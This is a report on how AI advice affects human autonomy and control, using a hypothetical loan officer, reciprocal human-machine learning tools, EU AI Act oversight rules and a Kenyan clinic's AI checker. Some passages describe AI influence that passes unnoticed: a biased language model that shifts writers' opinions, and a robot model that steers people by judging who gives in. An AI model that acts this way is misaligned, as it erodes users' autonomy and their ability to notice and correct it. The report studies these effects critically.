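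In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy, authenticity and agency. Authenticity, she explains in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, requires that a person's beliefs and values be their own, not the result of manipulation or other distorting influences. Agency, which overlaps with control, is the effective capacity to make choices and carry them out. It requires certain freedoms and worthwhile options.

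*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) keeps authenticity as a condition of autonomy and adds competence, meaning the mental capacities people need to govern themselves, such as memory, planning and self-control. It applies both conditions to one field of skill at a time, so a doctor could lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. This account suits the loan desk better because it separates the quality of Dana's judgement from her power over the outcome.

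Either condition can fail even when the advice is good. When the AI correctly recommends the bakery loan, Dana agrees because the AI is usually right. Her agreement can be competent, but only if she can recognise the files on which the AI is likely to fail. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI users mostly can't recognise such cases. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and they know that the image will be inaccurate. Pilots memorise what to do when a warning light comes on. But an AI's answer about a kind of business absent from its training data may look just like its other answers. Without warning signs, people have trouble deciding when to go along with the AI and when to stop and think. One way to test Dana's competence is to swap the bakery's file for a similar one on which the AI is wrong. If she would have signed that too, her own judgement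 contributed nothing to the good result.

Authenticity can fail even if Dana passes this test. Suppose she used to care about lending to first-time owners in the poorer part of town, and accepted a few more defaults as a result. After a year of advice based only on the chance of default, she cares about little else. The bakery meets both her old and new standards, so the decision doesn't reveal the change. Buijsman and colleagues do not count every change of values as a loss, since people's values normally develop with their work. They propose that, at minimum, the person must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits the kind of person, or loan officer, she wants to be.

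In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. The participants tended to write in line with the bias, and to express the same view when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it contradicted that opinion. The experiment is good evidence that influence can go unnoticed, but because it measured opinions straight after a writing task, it is much weaker evidence that a professional's values would drift over a year.

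### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapon systems, and notes that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. The paper draws on the philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

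Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with people who are in the loop without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to steer it. Someone else may have real power to intervene but a mistaken idea of what the machine can do. To say what is missing, they borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions:

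- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

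A system can give right answers and still fail the tracking condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. Dana's AI might mark down firms that submit handwritten accounts, because many such firms in the old files defaulted. The bank could check by typing up the accounts and running the file again. If the recommendation changes, the AI is responding to the handwriting.

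Tracing can fail even if everybody is conscientious. In a military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the condition. At the bank, the data team may know that the AI has seen very few restaurants and assume loan officers allow for this. Dana knows she is responsible for her loans, but nobody has told her that the AI has seen so few restaurants.

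These conditions apply to the system as a whole, and the reasons it tracks need not be the user's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules, but possibly not a driver's personal reading of them. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. The bank's AI could therefore meet both conditions while Dana has no say, because it follows the credit committee's policy and the head of credit understands it and answers for it. The definition of a continuing system gives the decision to Dana, so we must also ask what she herself can determine.

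### The decision, the delegation and the adaptation

In an ongoing system, a user can control individual decisions, what she delegates, and how the AI adapts to her.

Dana controls the single decision if she can approve a loan, refuse it or change its terms, and the bank then does what she decided. Liu and Xu likewise say that a diagnostic tool must let a physician change an AI conclusion she disputes, and that the change must take effect.

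Control over delegation means choosing which parts of the work the AI does. Prunkl describes a "decide-to-delegate" model, proposed by Floridi and Cowls, in which people freely choose which decisions to hand over and can take them back. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, adds that any handover of decision-making authority should be explicit and intended, and should not normally happen in secret. Nobody hid anything from Dana, but her habit of skimming bank statements still falls short of this because she never decided to leave the statements to the AI.

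Control over adaptation means that Dana has a say in what the AI learns from her. A system can give her complete control over single decisions and none over adaptation. Suppose the AI also recommends the size of each loan. In March a flood closes the main road, and until it reopens, Dana lends eleven shops a third less than they asked for. The bank carries out all eleven decisions. In April it retrains the AI on her files, and the new version recommends a third less for every shop in town. She can correct each recommendation, and by June she has done so forty times. But her screen doesn't show what the AI learned from the March loans, and she can't mark the cuts as temporary or go back to the previous version. She still decides every loan, but she can't stop the AI from treating a temporary cut as a general rule.

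### How to measure control

An audit of Dana's control over single decisions would start with her right to override. The auditor can read the bank's rules, but should also check whether her overrides take effect and what consequences she faces for them. NarxCare, for example, is an AI system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors may prescribe more than it advises, but Buijsman and colleagues report that those who do are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence or even being prosecuted. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as harm to the doctors' autonomy. In this report's terms it is mainly a loss of control, because a doctor's judgement may be as good as ever.

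The auditor should also list which options the user can select. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes an experiment in which people monitoring drones had six possible actions for resolving a critical situation. In three of the four conditions, a simulated AI greyed out and disabled actions it would not recommend. Participants still made the final choice, but only from the remaining actions. Users also need time, skill, knowledge and accessible controls to intervene effectively, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022).

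Dana's override rate measures how often she uses her right to override the AI, and appropriate reliance measures how well she uses it. Neither measure isolates the AI's effect on her, because she may have reached the same decision on her own when she agrees with it.

To isolate that effect, the bank has to hold the file constant and vary the recommendation. It could take 200 closed files and assign each one a recommendation at random, 100 to approve and 100 to refuse, regardless of what the AI really advised. The AI's influence on Dana is then:

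influence = share she approves when the AI recommends approval − share she approves when it recommends refusal

Influence is zero if the recommendation makes no difference to her and 100 points if she always follows it. After the test, the bank can measure her sense of control by asking her to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the decisions were her own. In this invented example, the bank tests Dana twice and Omar once.

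| | Approves when AI recommends approval | Approves when AI recommends refusal | Influence | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, January | 62 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 14 points | 5.0 |
| Dana, December | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 75 points | 6.2 |
| Omar, December | 58 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 8 points | 3.5 |

Dana feels more in control in December than in January, although the AI's influence on her is more than five times as large. She knows that the override button works, and because she seldom disagrees with the AI, she seldom feels pressure from it. Omar disagrees with it on many files and finds it overbearing, but it barely changes what he decides. With 100 files in each column, his 8 points could easily be chance, but Dana's increase could not. If the bank relied on the survey alone, it would worry about Omar, even though the AI influences Dana more.

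*Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the EU's AI Act, claims that oversight allows people to intervene, and that this "guarantees AI-assisted decisions rather than AI-driven decisions". The numbers from Dana's 200 cases are a reason to doubt this, since Dana could have intervened in every one.

A large influence can be reasonable, though, because the real AI is usually right, while the test's random recommendations are wrong half the time. Trusting the advice therefore makes more sense at work than in the test. The bank should consider the figure alongside her score on files that the AI gets wrong. The bank also has to warn officers that some of the test advice is false, which will probably make them more careful than usual, so the test may understate the AI's influence. The bank can't run the test on live applications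 without harming real borrowers.

Delegation and adaptation need their own tests. The bank could plant an inconsistency in a test file to see whether Dana still checks bank statements. To find out what the AI learned from the flood, the bank could retrain two copies, one with the eleven March loans and one without, and compare their recommendations. The comparison would show Dana, before the bank installed the update, that a temporary measure for eleven shops had changed the advice for all shops.

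### Does deferring to a better adviser reduce autonomy?

By December, the AI alone is right on 86% of files and Dana alone on 70%. Suppose she makes it a rule to follow the AI unless an applicant tells her something that isn't in the file.

The best case that Dana keeps her autonomy comes from Prunkl. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Nobody forced her to ask him, and nobody will force her to eat what he buys, so she has hardly given up her autonomy. Prunkl concludes that delegation, including to AI, is compatible with autonomy as long as it is voluntary and rests on informed consent. Depending on the AI is a problem only if the dependence is illegitimate or morally indefensible. People already depend on electricity and on one another, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it.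 One could add that Dana wants to lend to people who will repay, and that turning down help just to feel independent would work against that aim. Buijsman and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a programmer who can no longer write code as well unaided may have lost nothing important if the code she writes with AI is better than what she used to write.

The best case against this begins with whether Dana is informed. Sarah can check her shopping the same evening, but Dana learns of a bad approval months later, never learns of a mistaken refusal, and gets no warning on the files where the AI tends to fail. She knows how good it is on average, but that doesn't help her decide when to stop following it. It is also unclear whether she can take the work back, since her right to do so becomes less useful every year if her skill fades. People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop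 using it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI went on making more errors than a group that had never had it, even after the researchers took the AI away. Finally, shopping isn't Sarah's profession, but judging loans is Dana's, and the bank pays her to do it.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Prunkl argues only that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and AI that works by itself, and accepts that particular systems can undermine autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with autonomy within a field of skill. Dana may be managing her working life sensibly by deferring and still be losing her autonomy as a judge of loans. Whether that loss matters depends largely on whether she could tell when to stop deferring, which the bank can test.

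It also depends on what she defers about. Whether a borrower is likely to default is a factual question, so the estimate of an AI with a better record deserves more weight than her hunch. But that record doesn't make the AI a better judge of how much risk to accept to keep the last shop in a village open, which depends on values. A recommendation to approve or refuse combines both judgments, so if she follows it, she also defers on values, perhaps without noticing. If the AI gave her only the estimated chance of default, she would still decide how much risk to accept.

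### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it or not use the system at all, and interrupt or stop the system, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*.

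The EU AI Act's strictest human oversight rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, this is the only rule in the Act that specifies a number of people, and it has exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

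Article 14 is mostly about what overseers can do. It covers the right to override and some of the conditions for using it well, but it sets no limit on how much an AI may influence the person who signs. The abilities it lists don't include a say in how the AI adapts. Dana's desk could probably meet these requirements in December, with influence at 75 points, if she had the training and the controls to disagree.

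Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged but let the Commission limit how far it applies to some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

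If Dana's bank were in the EU, her signature would not take the AI out of the high-risk class. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's draft view that human involvement does not affect the classification. But the credit entry in Annex III covers natural persons, so it would apply when the AI scores a sole trader and probably not when it scores a company. A private bank's system in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that retrains its AI every three months would have to work out whether an update counts as such a change.

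## How can both sides learn while people keep the decision?

At the loan desk, the AI learned the wrong lesson from Dana's flood loans, and she had no way to see or correct it on her screen. Dana learned from the AI mostly by getting used to it. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), by Te'eni and colleagues, aims to make both kinds of learning deliberate. It sets out how experts and a machine-learning model can repeatedly give each other feedback, and describes a tool called Fusion, in which they jointly classify text messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. Experts can't read everything on such forums, and a model alone often misses the context that gives a message its meaning.

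### Learning in pairs

In *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023) draw on Jörg's theory of reciprocal learning between two people and on Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying texts with a partner. In Havruta, two students read a passage, and each explains her interpretation to the other and defends it, with neither acting as the teacher. Explaining her interpretation exposes gaps in it, and her partner's objections show her what she missed.

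To work like this, a model has to give reasons a person can examine, and the person has to reply with more than a label. Unlike a student, who can change her mind mid-argument, a model like the loan desk's changes only when somebody retrains it. Whoever decides when to retrain it, and on what data, therefore has a power that neither student has.

*Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the strict condition that both sides must learn something about the task itself. Learning only how to communicate better with the other side doesn't count. An analyst who has only learned how to phrase her comments so that the software accepts them would not meet this condition.

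The condition excludes some systems in which both sides change. For instance, *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) uses the term "reciprocal learning" for a cycle in which a classifier learns to recognise a person's intention to open or close from signals in the body. The person then practises producing signals that the classifier can tell apart, and the researchers retrain it on the new signals. Training people this way makes sense there, because the person only wants the machine to recognise what she intends. In a decision system, the same habit would be harmful. If Dana began to refuse unusual businesses because the AI predicts her decisions better when she does, the AI's predictions would improve but her lending would get worse.

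Nixdorf and colleagues searched all academic disciplines for systems in which people and machines both learn from a shared task. Of the 72 publications they judged relevant, 35 were mainly conceptual and 37 presented use cases or illustrative examples. Fusion is among the cases that meet their condition.

### One cycle with Fusion

Noor, a hypothetical analyst, uses a tool like Fusion to separate professional hackers from amateurs on a forum. The two posts below are invented, but the steps follow the method's published outline.

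The model has labelled a batch of posts, and Noor sees each label with an explanation. It labelled one short post, which offers stolen access, "amateur" because the post contains hardly any technical terms. Noor disagrees because the seller insists on payment through a third party who holds the money until the buyer is satisfied, and in her experience only people with a reputation to protect do that. She changes the label to "professional", writes down why, and adds the payment phrase to the model's keywords.

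The second post is long and boastful, and Noor would have called it amateur. The model has labelled it professional, and the explanation highlights a phrase that several established sellers also use in their posts. Noor had never noticed the phrase. She checks the earlier posts, accepts the label and adds the phrase to her notes on how professionals write.

After the batch, the developers retrain the model on Noor's labels and the revised keywords, and the next cycle begins. The model has learned about payment, and Noor has learned about a phrase. According to Nixdorf and colleagues, Fusion combines a pre-trained model with supervised learning, which treats people's labels as the correct answers. When the expert and the model disagree, training therefore uses the expert's label. Like Dana's notes on seasonal firms, that label doesn't settle the case itself, because the police may already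 have acted on the model's label.

Treating the expert's label as correct can also reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose the highlighted phrase was a coincidence and Noor was wrong to change her label to match the model's. The next version will then be trained on that mistake as her label and become more confident about the phrase. To detect this, the software would have to keep the labels she gave before and after seeing the model's. The developers could then check whether the labels she changed turn out to be wrong more often than the ones she kept.

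Noor's control is also limited by the division of work in Fusion, which Nixdorf and colleagues classify as static. The expert and the model keep the same parts from one cycle to the next. This is the usual arrangement in the literature they reviewed, with 26 publications listed as static and nine as dynamic. A static division prevents Noor from losing work to the model without noticing, but it also prevents her from handing over a kind of post she is tired of reading. A later chapter, *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), proposes a procedure for delegating tasks dynamically, which starts by settling how much autonomy the machine should have. The chapter argues that performance can't be the only basis for dividing the work, because people and machines learn differently. If every post went to whichever of the two was better at it today, Noor would soon stop seeing the posts she could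 learn from.

### What the evaluations measured

Te'eni and colleagues developed Fusion in two case studies, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks, and then ran two experiments that tracked how people and the model learned over eight cycles. An earlier paper on the same tool, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021), found that experts could improve the model's classifications over time, and that both expert and model developed their knowledge of how to classify, which the paper calls "conceptualization".

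The later study *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Noor's work. Two cybersecurity experts used the method to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum, and detection became more accurate over time. The researchers assessed what the experts had learned using concept maps, which are diagrams of the ideas a person uses and the links between them. The experts' maps of hackers' capabilities, intentions and behaviour also improved. *Detecting terrorist influencers using reciprocal human-machine learning* (2024) applied the method to 6,000 posts from jihadist forums and concluded that better detection and a deeper understanding were feasible.

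These results show that this kind of cycle can run on real material, and that the experts end up with more developed ideas. They are much weaker evidence that the reciprocal feedback helped. Two experts who label 6,651 messages by any method will probably understand hackers better afterwards, and a model usually improves with more labels. To separate these effects, researchers would need a second group of experts to label the same messages for the same number of hours without the model's labels or explanations, and would then need to retrain a second copy of the model on those labels. Each group would also need more than two people.

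Accuracy is also harder to establish here than in lending. A borrower eventually repays or doesn't, but nobody may ever learn whether a professional wrote a post. If the experts' own labels serve as the standard, accuracy means agreement between experts and model, which also rises when the experts' labels move towards the model's. Experts who had never used Fusion could provide an independent standard by labelling a reserved set of messages.

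Richer concept maps don't guarantee better decisions either. Noor might draw twice as many links between motives and methods and still not spot the posts that the model gets wrong. Nixdorf and colleagues sorted the human learning in their sample by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning outcomes used in education. Fourteen publications, two of them about Fusion, reached "analysis", the highest level in the sample. None aimed at "evaluation", which is learning to judge something against criteria. That gap is worrying because judging the model's answers is a large part of keeping the decision.

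### A stable mode and an adaptive mode

A system has to change to keep up, but nobody can supervise it properly if it changes all the time. Moderators of online forums face both problems. In *AI, Meet Human*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out that moderators' guidelines are vague and often revised, and that events outside the platform can change whether a message is acceptable.

*What it takes to control AI by design* (2026) applies reciprocal human-machine learning to control and divides the life of a system into two modes. In the stable mode, people supervise a system that works as it is. In the adaptive mode, they help change it through reciprocal learning. Each mode and each level of the organisation needs its own control loop, meaning a way to compare what the system does with what it should do and correct the difference. The loops at one level have to agree with the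 aims and values of the level above.

At Noor's unit, the stable mode might last three months. The model stays fixed, and Noor checks a sample of its labels every week. She can correct a label or stop the system, but she doesn't alter the keywords. If errors exceed the unit's limit, or hackers start writing in a new way, the unit switches to the adaptive mode. Noor and the model then go through several cycles like the one above, until the errors on fresh posts stop falling. The head of the unit also has a loop, in which she decides, for example, that missing a professional is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Noor then has to weight errors in that proportion in her weekly check.

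The weekly check is difficult because professionals are rare. Suppose one in every 500 posts that the model dismisses as amateur is actually by a professional. If Noor checks 200 dismissed posts chosen at random, about two times in three she will find no mistakes, and the system will appear to make none. She would do better to check mainly the posts the model classified with the least confidence, plus a smaller random sample to catch its high-confidence mistakes.

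Splitting the modes helps people keep control because it gives learning a clear start and end. Dana's AI learned from the flood loans during ordinary work, when nobody was checking what it learned. With a separate adaptive mode, someone would at least have asked in April which of the March decisions the AI should learn from. But under this framework, much depends on who sets the limit that triggers the switch. If a distant data team sets it, Noor may see for weeks that the model has gone wrong but be unable to start the mode in which she could fix it.

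*What it takes to control AI by design* goes further, claiming that its designs ensure effective human learning and so enable people "to stay in the loop and stay in control". Learning is necessary for control because people who no longer understand the task can't supervise it. But learning isn't enough, since Noor could learn a great deal in every cycle and still have no power to refuse the next version.

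Punzi and colleagues make a similar assumption about the whole field. They divide systems that combine human and machine decisions into three families. In the first, a person accepts or rejects the machine's predictions. In the second, software assigns each case to either the person or the machine. In the third, called "Learn Together", the person and the machine repeatedly show and correct each other's reasoning before they reach a prediction. They think each family gives the person more control over the AI than the one before. That is true of control over how the machine reasons. It is not true of control over single decisions, because the person in the first family can overrule every prediction, while the person in the second never sees the cases assigned to the machine.

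### A robot that decides when to yield

In Fusion, the person's label counts as the right answer. In a 2017 model of people and robots by Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, the machine instead decides whether to guide the person or comply. Their example is a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room, where one of them has to face the door. The robot does better if it faces the door, because its sensors can then detect the exit, but the person may have started turning the table the other way. If they turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

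The model gives each person an adaptability, α, between 0 and 1. When the robot's strategy differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. She bases this on only the last few steps. *Socioduality* notes that this assumption, called bounded memory, lets current behaviour depend on recent history. The robot can't observe α, so it starts with a guess and revises it after each step. It then chooses the action with the best expected result over the rest of the task.

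A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this leads the robot to yield. Suppose people are either adaptable (α = 0.7) or stubborn (α = 0.1), and the robot starts by treating the two types as equally likely. The pair earns 20 points for succeeding the robot's way and 15 for succeeding the person's way. They lose 1 point each time the robot keeps turning its own way and the person doesn't switch.

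| Times she has held out | Chance that she is adaptable | Chance that she switches next | Expected gain from one more try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | +1.40 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | −0.04 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance in the second column. An adaptable person refuses 30 per cent of the time and a stubborn one 90 per cent, so one refusal lowers the chance that she is adaptable from 50 to 25 per cent. The gain is 5 points times the chance that she switches, minus 1 point times the chance that she doesn't. After two refusals the gain falls below zero, and the robot turns the table in the direction she prefers.

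Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their model in an online experiment where people watched video clips of the robot and chose at each step which way to turn the table. More of them ended up with the better strategy than when the robot simply learned and followed their preference. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy than one that never yielded. The task was short and nothing was at stake, so the experiment reveals little about a working partnership that lasts a year. But it did show that a machine can change what people do and keep their trust by giving way to those who resist.

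This result is uncomfortable for a decision system because the person gets her way only if she is stubborn, and the robot takes her refusal as evidence about her character. But she may have refused because of a glass cabinet beside the door, which the robot can't see. The model can't account for that reason because its designers fixed in advance which strategy is better. A loan AI built like this might repeat its advice to Omar once and to Dana five times because it has learned that Dana tends to give in, even though both officers would still have the right to decide. A better version would treat a refusal as possible evidence that the AI is wrong about the case, and would ask for the reason.

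Later work on this kind of adaptation has mostly studied physical tasks. Nixdorf and colleagues describe a balancing game in which Shafti and colleagues found that person and robot each adapted to the other's actions. They also describe experiments by van Zoelen and colleagues in which people and robots adapted to each other while solving problems together. Nixdorf and colleagues associate this collaborative type of system with short-term learning, which improves performance for a while but doesn't last much beyond the task. They also found that learning by reward, which many of these robots use, can need more rounds of practice than people can reasonably provide.

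### Control of updates

The person carrying the table can feel which way the robot is turning, but Dana found out what her AI had learned only when the new version started recommending smaller loans to everyone. People's control over how an AI adapts therefore depends heavily on what happens between retraining the model and using it.

An AI that updates too often can be hard for people to learn. Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans* describes an experiment in which fourteen people used their forearm muscles to move a cursor towards a moving target. Software decoded the muscle signals and recalibrated itself every twenty seconds. When the researchers made it adapt faster, performance fell, and people changed their muscle strategy less than they did with the slower version, apparently because the tool kept changing while they were trying to learn it. Moving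 a cursor is very different from deciding on loans, but the difficulty is general. Dana can learn where an AI tends to fail only if it keeps failing in the same places for long enough.

This is also why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions when a person works with it. Suppose Noor's unit tests two versions on 1,000 posts that independent experts have labelled. The old version labels 880 correctly and the new one 900. The new version corrects 60 of the old mistakes but makes 40 new ones. Noor knows the old version well and catches 70 per cent of its familiar mistakes, but only 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones. For simplicity, assume she never overrules a correct label.

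| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone is right | 880 | 900 |
| Familiar mistakes, and how many Noor catches | 120, catches 84 | 60, catches 42 |
| New mistakes, and how many Noor catches | none | 40, catches 8 |
| Right after Noor's corrections | 964 | 950 |

The model has improved by 20 posts, but the joint result has fallen by 14. Noor may eventually learn the model's new mistakes, but if the next update arrives first, she will have to start again.

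Testing the new version beside the old one would reveal this before it did any damage. For a month, both versions label every incoming post, but Noor sees only the old version's labels. The unit then examines the posts on which the two disagree. In the example there are 100, few enough for Noor to read in a day or two, and they show her what the new version would change. At the loan desk, the same test would have revealed the lesson from the flood loans before it affected any other shop.

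The next step is an approval gate, where a named person has to agree before the new version goes into use. The gate lets Noor refuse the update after the side-by-side test, or accept it on condition that the developers first remove a particular lesson. Without it, she would only learn from the test what was going to happen to her. But she shouldn't be the only judge, because she might approve whichever version agrees with her most, and the unit would then preserve her mistakes along with her knowledge. It would be safer to write down the conditions for approval before anyone sees the results, for example that the new version must not miss more professionals than the old one. Where 60 loan officers share one AI, they can't each have a veto, so the bank would need a small group of them to decide for the rest. An officer who disagreed with that group would have less control over adaptation than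 Noor has.

Some problems appear only in use, so the bank also needs to be able to return to the previous version, which is called rollback. It therefore has to keep the old model and its settings, and record which version advised on which application. If the bank rents its AI from a company that withdraws old versions, Dana may be unable to use her right to go back.

Even a perfect rollback restores only the AI. If the bank reinstalls the March version in June but leaves the eleven flood loans unmarked in its files, the AI will learn the same false rule at the next retraining. The bank must also remove those loans from the training data or label them as temporary exceptions. The applicants who received smaller loans in April and May won't get the difference unless someone reviews their cases. Dana has also spent two months working with the faulty version. If she now thinks of a third less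 as the normal amount for a shop, she will keep lending that way after the rollback, and her new decisions will become training data.

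## What happened when clinicians in Kenya worked with an AI that checks their decisions?

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an AI in February 2024 and has rebuilt it since. More than a thousand patients visit the clinics every day. Most see a clinical officer, who has about three years of training and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Unlike Dana, the clinical officer writes down her own findings and plans first. The AI, called AI Consult, then comments on them, and she can revise them or leave them as they are.

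### A button for second opinions

In the first version, a clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the patient's electronic record. The software sent her notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed logs that show use rising from 4 per cent in February 2024 to 47 per cent that September, so the network as a whole could have reached 60 per cent only after that. In interviews, clinicians said that they often skipped the button when a case looked familiar, which is risky because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees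 no reason to ask for advice.

Clinicians also often left their notes unchanged after pressing the button for advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. In 62 per cent of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful guidance about a risk in the clinician's plan, but the clinician kept to the plan.

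The panel also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8 per cent, whereas Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none. At the panel's rate, 100 cases should contain about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58 per cent), but only 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. The same paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, which would be alarming, since the person deciding is supposed to filter out bad advice. But the two percentages aren't quite comparable. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing could be counted as having adopted harmful advice,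 although the original mistake was her own.

### A check on every visit

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically, without a button. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends her notes to GPT-4o and shows the result as a traffic light. Green is a tick. Yellow is a bell that she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up for problems that look dangerous. She has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she doesn't have to follow its advice.

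In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI flagged the high heart rate in her notes, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says that without the alert she would have sent him home.

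With the button, clinicians controlled which cases the AI looked at as well as what they decided. The new version took away their control over which cases, because the AI now checks every visit. Given how clinicians had used the button, this is probably better for patients.

Penda's staff needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first, the AI checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so the staff moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field. But closing a red alert then also triggered another check, so the AI read half-written notes and raised another red alert. Engineers removed that trigger. They also added the green tick, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

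The thresholds needed just as much work. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered one. Asking for the missing details wasn't unreasonable, but supplying all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another case, in which the AI flagged a child's notes for lacking a blood pressure reading, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Clinicians reported such problems in surveys and online discussions, and staff watched them at work in every clinic. In the first two weeks, about 13 per cent of clinicians' ratings of the AI's comments were negative. After that, the weekly figure stayed between 4 and 7 per cent.

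The AI therefore improved because Penda's staff rewrote its instructions and changed when and how its comments appeared. GPT-4o did not learn from the clinicians' decisions. This takes more work than automatic retraining, but it avoids what happened with Dana's flood loans, because somebody had to choose each lesson before it affected the advice. Clinicians could complain and make suggestions, and Penda's managers decided what to change.

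During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the AI had raised several red alerts, including a recommendation to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet show red alerts reliably or record who had acknowledged them. If she did not, she still had the right to decide on treatment, but had to do so without the AI's warnings.

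### Fewer errors, with coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't, over 39,849 visits (their own exclusions leave 39,579, but the difference is too small to matter). They then gave the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits to 108 physicians, who didn't know an AI was involved.

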